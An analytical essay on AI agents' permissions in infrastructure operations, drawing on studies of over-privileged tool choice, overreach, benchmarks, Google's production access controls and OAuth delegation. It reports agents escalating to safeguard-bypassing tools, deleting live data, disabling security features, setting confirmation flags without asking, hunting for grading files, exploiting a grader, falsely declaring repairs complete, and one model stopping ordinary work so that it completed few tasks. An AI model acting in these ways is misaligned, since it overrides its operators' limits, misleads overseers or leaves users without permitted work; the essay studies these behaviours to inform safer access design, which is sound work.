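Some designers of access control have deliberately relied on people's caution. In one scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa review, employees spend from a budget to get permissions, and those who spend it quickly are more likely to face an audit. The designers expected this to make people choose less powerful permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa conclude that a program must enforce an agent's budget, because an agent "has no fear of audit". The same reasoning applies to the ordinary deterrents in an operations team, such as losing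 one's job or having to explain an outage to colleagues. A model can produce text about these consequences, and training can make it behave cautiously, but it doesn't bear them.

### Do agents choose more power than they need?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents refrain from using more powerful tools when standard ones would do. It uses 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task. Three are standard, and three are more powerful tools that reach more data, affect more systems or bypass a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent has to change the name of an employee's manager. It can use the personnel system, which checks the change and notifies those concerned, or write directly to the company's database and skip the checks.

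The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error that had nothing to do with permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent had five turns to retry, try another standard tool, switch to a powerful one or give up. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every standard tool. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

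Tool failures drove much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in another 13, and after trying two in another 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with eight models and also tested three small models with no tool failures. Two of the three, both from the Qwen family, used a powerful tool in 6 and 8 per cent of scenarios when every tool worked, but made an over-privileged choice in 63 and 57 per cent when tools failed.

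The repeat also exposed a weakness in the original count. Every standard tool worked on the second call, so a patient agent never needed a powerful one. But the original measure ignored an agent that tried each standard tool once and then switched. Counting every use of a powerful tool changes the picture for several models:

| Model | Over-privileged choice, all scenarios (Yang and colleagues) | Over-privileged choice, infrastructure only (Yang and colleagues) | Over-privileged choice in the repeat (Parkinson and colleagues) | Any use of a powerful tool in the repeat (Parkinson and colleagues) |
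|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 51.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 37.5% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 46.4% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Kimi K2.5 seems fairly restrained by the original measure, but it eventually used a powerful tool in most scenarios. The two experiments produced similar results for some models but very different results for Llama, which often responded to an error in the repeat experiment by calling a tool that did not exist. Differences in tool order and in how the models were run may explain some of the gaps.

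Unlike the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. As a result, it completed only 20 per cent of the tasks. An engineer would probably have waited a minute and tried again, which would have worked.

### Does the result carry over to operations?

The infrastructure scenarios give little reason to expect agents to behave better on infrastructure than on other tasks. On average, the eleven models Yang and colleagues tested made over-privileged choices in about 34 per cent of infrastructure scenarios and 27 per cent of business ones. In the repeat, the rate for infrastructure was close to the average for all subjects. However, only 56 of the 544 scenarios concern infrastructure, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 7.1 per cent represents four scenarios.

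The experiment differs from real operations in ways that could raise or lower the rate. An agent working under an engineer's role usually has a shell that accepts thousands of commands, without short descriptions showing which are powerful. In a real outage, the less powerful route may also fail permanently, and using the more powerful one may then be correct. The constant failures are somewhat realistic, because companies call on an operator when something is broken. This makes the experiment a better guide to incident response than to routine maintenance. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, so the individual rates will become outdated sooner than the finding that failures make escalation more likely.

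InfraBench comes closer to real work because its agents ran real commands on real machines. A language model reviewed the logs and flagged 27 of the 16,511 commands. In 22 of these, the agent was looking for the test's grading files. The other five were destructive or bypassed a safeguard. Agents deleted live data from one copy of a replicated database, wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its cluster, and switched off a Linux security feature across seven machines because one of the feature's rules was faulty.

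Gao and colleagues warn that their counts, including the five in 16,511, are not "a calibrated risk rate". The review did not record which commands it had cleared, and some attempts left no log. The figure is also not comparable with Yang and colleagues' percentages, which count scenarios rather than commands. Because every InfraBench agent had root access from the start, the test could not show whether an agent would seek more privileges than it had been given.

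Instructions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Parkinson and colleagues told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating, and they labelled each tool with its level of privilege. With both measures in place, the share of scenarios in which the model used any powerful tool fell from 16 to 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 77 to 39 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen's rate is still far too high for an agent that can delete production systems. The labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool.

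Training a model to refuse malicious requests does not reliably produce this kind of restraint. Yang and colleagues applied such training to two small models, and both became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks. Over-privileged choices fell slightly in one, from 69 to 63 per cent, but rose in the other from 50 to 61 per cent. Training specifically aimed at choosing less powerful tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices from 65 to 27 per cent with little effect on its general abilities. A company that wants a cautious operator should therefore check whether a model uses more power than it needs on harmless tasks, because a high refusal rate on harmful ones is weak evidence of caution.

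### Do agents stop and ask?

Evaluations from 2026 found that current models sometimes go beyond what the user authorised, at a rate that depends heavily on the situation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found little overreach on average in three recent models but a great deal in particular circumstances. *SNARE* (2026), which designed its scenarios to elicit overreach, found it in about one in five harmless tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

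The host program can partly compensate for a model's lack of hesitation. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four agent products. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask whether to continue, exceeded the user's authority in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The three products that continue by default exceeded it in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent, depending on the product.

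Stating the limits of a task also helps prevent overreach. When Qu and colleagues removed the passage that told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, what it was allowed to do, its rate of overreach rose from zero to 17.1 per cent. Engineers often leave such limits unstated because they can expect a colleague who is asked to "tidy up this folder" to know not to delete the only copy of the production passwords.

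Confirmation steps designed for people may not make an agent pause. Having to type "delete" in a web console interrupts a person's habit and makes them look at the screen again, but a model can fill in a required confirmation like any other value. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports runs in which a user had requested a deletion and the tool accepted a confirmation flag. In 135 of 160 runs, the model set the flag on its first call, before the tool had asked for confirmation and without asking the user. A confirmation flag is therefore not proof that a person has confirmed anything, although the result does not show that the model would confirm a mistaken deletion, since the user wanted the deletion in these runs.

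### Where an agent may be the safer operator

Human operators make mistakes too. An engineer woken at three in the morning, with customers waiting and production and staging windows open side by side, may type the right command in the wrong window. Engineers also take shortcuts, commonly by switching off security features that get in their way. Hesitation is sometimes harmful too, as when an engineer who is afraid of making an outage worse waits for a colleague even though a safe fix is available.

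An agent does not tire over a shift as a human does, so it can read a long configuration file as readily at the end as at the beginning. It can also list everything that depends on a volume before touching it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa write that designers of earlier access-control schemes worried that people would not put up with weighing the price of every permission, whereas an agent can consider a price at every step without "decision fatigue".

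An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the host program may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a director of AI safety at Meta. By her own account, she had told it to wait for her approval, and the instruction disappeared when the agent summarised its history. An engineer can also forget an instruction, but is unlikely to lose all memory of being told to ask first.

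Agents can also be good at following written rules. In Lim and Neo's evaluation, two of the three models usually overrode a file's protection, but neither did so in any of 100 sessions when explicitly told not to. The third, Kimi K3, still did so in 13 sessions. A checklist may therefore work better for an agent than for an engineer who has stopped reading it, provided that someone has tested that particular model with it.

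An agent may not make checks it is able to make unless it is prompted. InfraBench's agents had time to inspect the systems they were repairing, but they often stopped once the service appeared healthy. They passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the repair worked and 80.9 per cent of those on whether it would last, such as through a restart. They passed 38.9 per cent of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, although these came from only two tasks. In 15 of the 18 configurations, at least one attempt missed a hidden setting that was still affecting the system. A checklist that named the setting might have helped, but an engineer would have needed to know where to look to write it.

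None of these results shows whether agents make more mistakes than engineers. Gao and colleagues rank agents against one another, and Yang and colleagues compare models, but neither study scores engineers on the same tasks. The best InfraBench configuration completed 77.8 per cent of its attempts perfectly. Without a human score, it is impossible to tell whether a competent engineer would do better or worse in half an hour on an unfamiliar system. Because InfraBench agents work through the same interfaces as human operators, engineers could take the same 12 tasks under the same time limit, and the researchers could compare the damage as well as the number of successful repairs.

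## Should an agent hold the same permissions as the human operator?

A company that lets an agent operate its infrastructure can give it the engineer's permissions, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro, or fewer, as government security agencies advise. It can also start the agent with little access and extend it as the agent proves reliable. These policies overlap because engineers' own access differs between companies. Google has taken most direct access away from people and reserves it for reviewed programs, so an agent with a typical Google engineer's standing access could change very little in production by itself.

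### Equal permissions

Examples of companies giving agents the same permissions as their human operators are easier to find than published arguments for doing so. Amazon's rebuttal, for instance, doesn't defend AWS's reported practice as a policy. There is still a reasonable case for the practice.

One argument for giving an agent the same permissions as its operator is that the operator remains responsible for what it does. Access control should ensure that changes serve the organisation and that somebody answers for them. If an engineer may delete a volume to finish a task and is accountable for the deletion, it should not matter whether she types the command, runs a script or asks an agent. Giving the agent fewer permissions would then create maintenance work without adding protection.

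But being responsible for someone's work doesn't normally mean giving them your credentials. A manager who is responsible for a new engineer has good reason to limit what that engineer can do alone. Responsibility works partly by making people careful before they act. Crane was responsible for PocketOS's data, but that could not make him careful about a token whose powers he didn't know.

Outages provide a better argument for giving an agent the operator's permissions. An engineer called to an outage doesn't know which system is at fault, so nobody can list the necessary permissions beforehand. In *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, Google accepts that some of its teams can't determine in advance which commands they will need, and that removing all access might not be viable for engineers who have to keep services running.

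An agent with only partial access can leave a repair half done. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair faults in running business applications, such as an online shop and a chat system. On the twelve tasks with more than one fault, attempts that included every necessary action passed 53 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for attempts that included only some. The agents declared nearly all of these partial repairs complete.

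The same experiment shows that a full repair doesn't always need full access. The agents had only selected diagnostic and repair tools, plus, in some tasks, a limited shell or the source code of one service. Even so, 55 per cent of the attempts with usable records included every action in the reference solution. However, Fu and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that each task could be solved with the access provided. A real outage may need a permission that nobody foresaw, which is a reason to have a quick way of granting extra access. Google has one for its engineers, who can join a production role temporarily, typically for less than a day, once a colleague approves.

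A more practical objection is that people will work around the restriction. If the agent is not allowed to run a command, it prints the command, and a tired engineer pastes it into a terminal under her own role. The effect is the same as if the agent had run it, but the repair takes longer and the log names a person who may not have read the command.

The amount of pasting this would require depends on how many commands change the system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 simulated failures in live Kubernetes systems. Between 60 and 72 per cent of the agents' tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands, and the agents ran about 19 to 28 of these before first attempting a fix. An agent with read access could therefore do most of the investigation alone and leave the engineer far fewer commands to enter. Pasting those commands slows changes to a human pace, but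 an engineer who doesn't read them first adds no judgement.

### Could any tool have caused Amazon's outage?

Amazon is right that the misconfigured role behind the Cost Explorer outage would have let any tool or person do the same damage. That shows that access control failed, but not that the same permissions suit both an agent and a human operator.

Two operators may both be able to cause an outage, but one may be far more likely to do so. Suppose an engineer with the misconfigured role would delete the environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent with the same role would do so once in 100. These figures are invented, and Amazon has published no real ones. If they were right, Amazon's statement would still be true, but the company would have a much stronger reason to restrict the agent than the engineer.

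According to the Financial Times, Kiro had a human's permissions but not the second approver a human would usually need. If so, it had more effective authority than an engineer working under the normal rules. The outage can't show whether an agent is safe with the same permissions and the same checks.

Amazon's argument is strongest as a criticism of the role, which was too broad for any person or agent. A company can treat people and agents alike by restricting both. The peer review that Amazon introduced afterwards fits this reading, because the company's statement doesn't limit the requirement to AI tools.

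### Narrower permissions

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom oppose giving agents the same permissions as their human operators. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), they advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

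The agencies' reasons are that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that they may act differently when given identical prompts. A successful trial therefore does not establish what an agent will do next time. A company can keep an agent's speed and offset the risk by limiting what each action can reach. Such limits also help with unpredictability, because an administrator who can't foresee the agent's choices has to plan for the worst action its permissions allow.

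In one of the agencies' invented examples, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs and does so. An engineer with the same permissions would probably ask why someone outside the group wanted the logs deleted. Limiting the agent's write access to the files that patches replace would have protected the logs, however the agent interpreted the request.

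The advice is less absolute than "low-risk tasks only" suggests, because the agencies also call for human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and for temporary credentials when it performs privileged actions. These measures would be unnecessary if agents never did such work, so the most consistent reading is that an agent should act alone only where the risk is low. The document relies on expert judgement and illustrative scenarios, and does not measure how far narrowing permissions reduces damage.

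Fu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They cite an experiment in which coding agents overstepped a boundary in 56 to 68 per cent of runs when their instructions for operations work did not state the limits. In their own 3,000 trials, the agents had narrower permissions than an administrator, but these still allowed more than the task did. In 448 trials, or about 15 per cent, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. Most of these changes affected a different subsystem from the one with the fault. In 57 cases the agent changed the right setting but moved it beyond its permitted range. The agents' tools accepted all these changes.

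### Zero Touch Production

Google developed its approach to production access before AI agents, in response to human error. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk, attributes many outages to people mistyping commands, accidentally running tests against production or making mistakes in configuration files. Under Google's solution, called Zero Touch Production, every change must be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made by a person through an audited emergency mechanism called "breakglass".

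A Google case study in the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes how an engineer stops a running job through a proxy, a program that stands between her and the servers. She sends her usual command to the proxy, which logs the request and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group. Because the command is sensitive, someone in a second group, the lead administrators, must approve it before the proxy runs it and returns the output. The servers reject administrative commands from any other source, except in an emergency.

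The proxy can also spread restarts over time, so a mistake does not hit every machine at once. It acts on the engineer's behalf and adds no powers of its own. For many routine tasks, Google also replaces general commands with small interfaces that each do one thing, so an engineer who can only request a service restart can't delete the service's data by mistyping.

Google estimates that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or made less damaging about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated, though the case study doesn't explain the method. The estimate still gives some idea of how much trouble direct human access causes at a company with experienced engineers. Google also decided that its engineers had too many permissions, which weakens the assumption that an engineer's permissions are the right starting point for an agent's.

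A policy of trusting software over people does not necessarily favour agents, because Zero Touch Production relies on software that people have reviewed and whose behaviour they can predict. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the same book by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes Zero Touch Production's tools as making "predictable and controlled changes". Someone can read a program that replaces failed servers, test it, and work out which commands it might issue. Google also checks that most of its production software comes from peer-reviewed source code.

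An agent that chooses its own commands doesn't fit Google's definition of a trusted workload. A reviewer can confirm that the host program passes the model's commands to a shell, but can't check the commands themselves because the model hasn't generated them yet. The same reviewed program might list volumes today and delete one tomorrow. The definition also excludes software that processes arbitrary untrusted data, as an agent that reads customers' support tickets arguably does. Such software has to run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can affect.

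An agent can still work within Google's model if it takes the engineer's place. It would send requests to the proxy, which would run harmless commands at once and hold risky ones for a person to approve. Alternatively, the agent could write a program for a recurring task, and the company could give production access to that fixed program once engineers had reviewed it. Writing and reviewing a program would take too long during an unfamiliar outage in the middle of the night, but most maintenance is familiar and can wait.

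A company that copies an engineer's permissions to an agent should leave out breakglass access, the emergency mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may come to use it every day unless coworkers review each use. Agents are also more likely to escalate when their standard tools fail, which is when an operator would use breakglass.

Google's approach also has drawbacks. The proxy is expensive to maintain, and engineers can make mistakes in its policies. If the proxy fails, administrators may lose their normal route to production, so Google runs several copies. A small company may not have enough engineers to write the interfaces, let alone to approve one another's commands at night.

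### Permissions earned by measured reliability

The six agencies recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation starts an agent with limited actions, evaluates it continuously, and extends or reduces its access based on the results. The organisation can then start with narrower permissions and still benefit as agents improve. This approach requires a measure of reliability that predicts what the agent will do in production.

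Benchmarks for operations work are the obvious candidate. ITBench, an early one, tests agents on IT tasks that include repairing failed services. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) cites its early results, in which agents succeeded on 13.8 per cent of these operations tasks. Later tests with newer models have produced much higher scores:

| Benchmark | Figures from | Tasks | What an agent must do to pass | Result |
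|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench, early results | *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* | 42 operations scenarios | Clear the alert | 13.8% |
| SREGym, May 2026 | Clark and colleagues | 90 failures | Remove the fault and restore the system to health | Best 78.5%; best 60.7% if the diagnosis must also be right |
| Incident-Arena, October 2026 | Fu and colleagues | 20 repairs | Restore service under traffic, make the repair last, and change nothing unpermitted | Best about 65% |

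The scores don't form a trend, because the tasks and standards differ. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting things until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. SREGym checks for a real repair but, according to Fu and colleagues, not for damage to other parts of the system, so an agent could in principle pass after deleting something nobody had asked it to touch. The SREGym score therefore leaves out the information a company most needs when deciding on permissions.

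SREGym's results also vary with the kind of failure. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed and repaired 60.8 per cent of the problems that Clark and colleagues had adapted from older benchmarks. It did the same for 28.2 per cent of the problems with new kinds of failure, which included faulty hardware and overloads that persist after their cause has gone. When a disk gave intermittent errors, Claude Code and another agent, Stratus, blamed the application every time and never suggested checking the disk. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The gap still suggests that an agent should earn access for one kind of work at a time.

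An agent that diagnoses a problem correctly may still fail to repair it. In SREGym, agents fixed 68 to 89 per cent of the problems they had diagnosed correctly, depending on the agent and conditions. They also fixed 22 to 62 per cent of the problems they had misdiagnosed, often by trying a standard remedy for the symptom or by making repeated attempts. Attempting repairs without knowing the cause may be acceptable when the remedy is a restart, but it would be reckless when the remedy is to delete something. Success at diagnosis should therefore qualify an agent only to read and advise.

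Incident-Arena is the best recent test of whether agents can repair a system without causing other trouble. The top-scoring configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed about 65 per cent of 60 attempts, which is a small sample. Of the 1,638 attempts that included every action in the reference solution, 41 per cent still failed. Some agents declared success before the service had recovered, while others spoiled their own repair, for example by fixing a connection limit and then raising it beyond its safe maximum. Across eight models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent and more than doubled the average cost.

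Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark called DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the scenarios and the best automated system 17.9 per cent. The result covers only one kind of database, and newer agents may have narrowed the gap, but it shows that a database administrator's permissions are not equally safe with every operator who can issue the right commands.

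Test results may also make an agent look better than it is. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Fu and colleagues removed obvious signs of a test from their instructions but still found agents looking for solution files. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own code on the machine that graded it.

### What success rate would justify which access?

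A success rate can't justify access by itself, because it doesn't distinguish harmless failures from destructive ones. An agent that repairs 65 per cent of outages is useful if it leaves the rest untouched, but it may be a disaster if it deletes a database in 1 per cent of cases.

Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed and *B* the gain from each success. Let *d* be the share in which the agent does harm and *L* the average loss when it does. If other failures cost nothing, access is worth granting when *sB* is greater than *dL*, or equivalently when:

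*d* < *s* × *B* / *L*

The usual harm from read-only access is a wrong diagnosis that wastes an engineer's time. If a wrong diagnosis wastes about as much time as a right one saves, an agent is useful once it is right more than half the time. The agents in SREGym were right in 38 to 73 per cent of cases, so the better ones would be useful by this measure. Read-only access can do greater harm in some cases, such as on systems that hold secrets, or on damaged databases where opening the files can destroy data.

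The standard for changes is much stricter. The table below assumes a success rate of 65 per cent and uses three invented values for the loss. Its last column applies the rule of thumb that if an agent does no harm in *n* independent attempts, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*.

| Access | Loss from one harmful attempt, as a multiple of the gain from one success | Highest tolerable share of harmful attempts | Attempts without harm needed to show it |
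|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that are easy to undo | 10 | 6.5% | About 45 |
| Changes that can interrupt a service | 100 | 0.65% | About 460 |
| Irreversible changes to production data | 1,000 | 0.065% | About 4,600 |

Raising the success rate to 95 per cent would increase the tolerable share for irreversible changes only from 0.065 to 0.095 per cent. A vendor's claim of a better repair rate is therefore almost no help in deciding whether its agent should have permission to delete production data.

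Existing benchmarks are too small to show that an agent meets the stricter standards. Sixty attempts without any harm would show only that the rate of harm was below about 5 per cent. In Incident-Arena, unpermitted changes accounted for about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's failures, or roughly 4 per cent of all its attempts. Not every unpermitted change does harm, but if all of these had, Astra would just meet the standard for changes that are easy to undo and would miss the other two by a wide margin.

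The table probably understates the requirement. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 60 different tasks, and a new version of the model may behave differently enough to need testing again. Companies can gather more evidence by letting an agent propose commands, having engineers review them, and counting how many would have done harm. This takes time, but it uses the company's own systems, and the only risk comes from commands the engineers approve.

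It can be fair to demand thousands of harmless attempts from an agent but not from an engineer, because companies have other grounds for trusting engineers, including training, references and the consequences of carelessness. As Google's rules show, a company may still decide that these grounds aren't enough and require a second person for dangerous commands.

On present evidence, a company can reasonably give an agent wide read access, except to secrets and fragile systems. It can also let the agent make changes that are easy to undo, in the kinds of work where the agent has done well. There is far too little evidence to justify standing permission for irreversible changes in production, even if the engineer who started the agent has that permission.

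### Official advice and binding law

The six agencies' document is advice that organisations are not legally required to follow. So is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that run physical processes, such as those in dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. A wrong command to these systems can injure people, which restoring a backup cannot undo.

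The nine agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of physical infrastructure unless a person is involved, partly because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. For analysis, the agencies favour sending data out of the operational network, so that the AI system needs no lasting access to that network. An agent that predicts when a generator will fail could then work without permission to operate the generator.

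The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which complicates any plan to remove people's direct access. Google's engineers keep emergency access to production, but such access is useful only to people who can still operate the systems themselves.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can override or stop them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

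The Act defines safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure from physical damage or people from injury, such as one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre. An agent that restarts services or deletes storage volumes would probably fall outside this definition. Even where the duty applies, it requires effective human oversight but does not specify which permissions the AI system may have.

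## Under whose identity should an agent act?

If an agent works under an engineer's role, the company can't tell the two apart, so it can't give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer. The company could instead put the agent on a service account that several agents share, or give it its own identity and record whose task it is doing. The choice also determines what an investigator finds in the log and whether an administrator can stop the agent without stopping anyone else.

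### Three ways to identify the agent

Suppose the agent from the staging example has picked the wrong identifier and deleted a production volume. An administrator wants to know what happened and to stop the agent before it deletes another.

If the agent used the engineer's credential, the log names only the engineer's role. Withdrawing the credential stops the agent but also locks out the engineer, who may be the best person to repair the damage. The administrator could instead end the agent's process, if somebody knows which machine it is running on. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon, IBM and others, treats an agent's use of an engineer's credential as a typical failure. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes an agent that changes production settings with credentials reused from engineers, and *Who's Minding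 the Agent?* (2026), also from CoSAI, adds that the logs then implicate a person.

If agents share a service account, the control plane can tell them from people and apply a narrower policy to them. But if forty agents share the account, it needs every permission that any of them needs, and the log does not show which agent deleted a volume or who requested the work. Disabling the account stops all forty, some of them perhaps halfway through a repair. CoSAI tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption, but in the same document it allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one service-account identity.

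If the agent has its own identity and the system records the engineer's delegation to it, a policy can forbid the agent from deleting production volumes while the engineer keeps that permission. The log includes both identities, and the administrator can disable the agent without affecting the engineer's access.

| Arrangement | What the control plane can distinguish | Whom the log names | What to revoke | Who else loses access |
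|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's credential | Nothing between the engineer and the agent | The engineer | The engineer's credential | The engineer |
| Shared service account | Agents from people, but not one agent from another | The account | The account's credential | Every agent on the account |
| Own identity with recorded delegation | This agent, and the person it is working for | The agent and the engineer | The agent's identity, or this one delegation | Nobody, unless others use the same agent |

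Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself reduce its permissions. If an administrator copies the engineer's policy to the new identity, the agent can still delete the production volume. However, the log will distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's, so the company can count agents' and engineers' mistakes separately, which few companies can do today.

It is less clear what the identity should belong to. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should last only as long as a task or stay fixed. CoSAI wants a persistent identity for each agent and a separate one for each running copy, so that an administrator can stop one copy and leave the rest running. For high-risk work, it would tie the identity to a signed list of the code and model in use, and block the agent from high-impact actions if the loaded model does not match the list. A company that rents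 its model from a vendor would probably have to trust the vendor about which model is running.

### How a token can name two parties

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service. An authorisation server issues tokens, which the service accepts as evidence of what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), an internet standard, defines two ways for one party to act for another. If an agent acts for an engineer through impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

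For the stuck volume, a delegation could go like this:

1. The engineer signs in and receives a token. Its `sub` (subject) field holds her identity, and a `may_act` field can name the storage agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent proves its own identity and receives a token with the agent as its subject.
3. The host program sends both tokens to the authorisation server, hers as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. It names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs, such as detaching volumes in staging.
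4. The server validates both tokens, checks that this agent may act for this engineer, and applies the company's policy. If it agrees, it issues a new token with the engineer in `sub`, the agent in `act`, the permitted scope and an expiry time.
5. The agent presents the new token with its request, and the service can check and log both identities.

The standard does not guarantee this result. If the host program leaves out the `actor_token`, the server can only issue an impersonation token, which names the engineer alone. Even with both tokens, whether the new one names both parties depends on the server's policy. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that record the agent's actions as the engineer's.

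AWS's volume-deletion command takes AWS credentials rather than a token of this kind, so the company needs something to translate between them, such as a gateway, a program between the agent and the control plane. CoSAI recommends that gateways check the agent's token, evaluate the policy for each request, and pass on only a restricted credential. AWS's log would then show the role the gateway used, and the gateway's own log would name the agent and the engineer. To help investigators match the two logs, CoSAI recommends that all entries from one piece of work share a correlation identifier. It also recommends that each entry record the environment, the decision and the reason for it, and the version of the policy that produced the decision. That reason explains why the policy allowed the command, which is different from why the agent sent it.

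CoSAI's tokens can also carry a statement of intent, such as "process_invoice". A policy can check this statement, but if the model supplies it, it may reflect the model's own mistake. Similarly, the engineer's name in the token shows that she let the agent act for her within a certain scope, but not that she asked it to delete this volume. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In a review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three from end to end.

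Services may also record the agent in different ways. McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications do not define a consistent format for the `act` field across token types, so a search for one agent's actions could miss those that a service recorded in another format. McGuinness's individual proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, is not an adopted standard. It would distinguish the registered application, the person who authorises the work and the agent that does it, so that no service has to infer one from another.

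### Why the permissions should intersect

A token that names two parties leaves open whose permissions apply. The safe rule for delegated work is the intersection, under which the agent may do only what both the engineer and the agent are permitted to do. Suppose their permissions are:

- Engineer: {view volumes, delete staging volumes, delete production volumes}
- Agent: {view volumes, delete staging volumes, change firewall rules}

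The intersection is {view volumes, delete staging volumes}. It excludes production volumes because the company did not trust the agent with them, and it excludes firewall rules because the company did not trust the engineer with them.

The union contains all four permissions. The agent could delete production volumes, and the engineer could change firewall rules through the agent, so each would gain a power that the company had withheld. Plain inheritance causes only one of these problems at a time. If the agent takes over the engineer's set, it can delete production volumes. If it always uses its own set, anyone who can send it a request can change firewall rules. The second case is easy to overlook, because a company that has carefully given its agent a separate identity may still let a whole department send it requests.

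In CoSAI's example, an agent that processes invoices presents both the user's delegation and its own credential, and each gateway and interface enforces the limits of both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds the organisation's policy as a further limit on what a user can delegate. Token exchange can carry the resulting permissions, but Jones and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the authorisation server to work out what those permissions are.

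AWS supports part of this. A program that takes on a role can supply an extra policy for the session, and the resulting credential holds only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow, according to *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, an article by the training company KodeKloud. A gateway could take on the agent's role and supply the engineer's limits as the session policy. Somebody still has to translate her permissions into that policy and keep it up to date.

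### Sub-agents and shrinking authority

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. The storage agent might start a sub-agent to read the volume's history, a task that requires only permission to view volumes. Under the intersection rule, each new agent adds another set of permissions to the intersection, which can therefore never grow. CoSAI accordingly forbids any sub-agent's scope from exceeding the effective permissions of whoever delegated to it, and recommends narrowing the scope at every step.

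Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that three common frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) do not by default limit what a sub-agent can do with the credential it receives. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so the developer has to add the limits.

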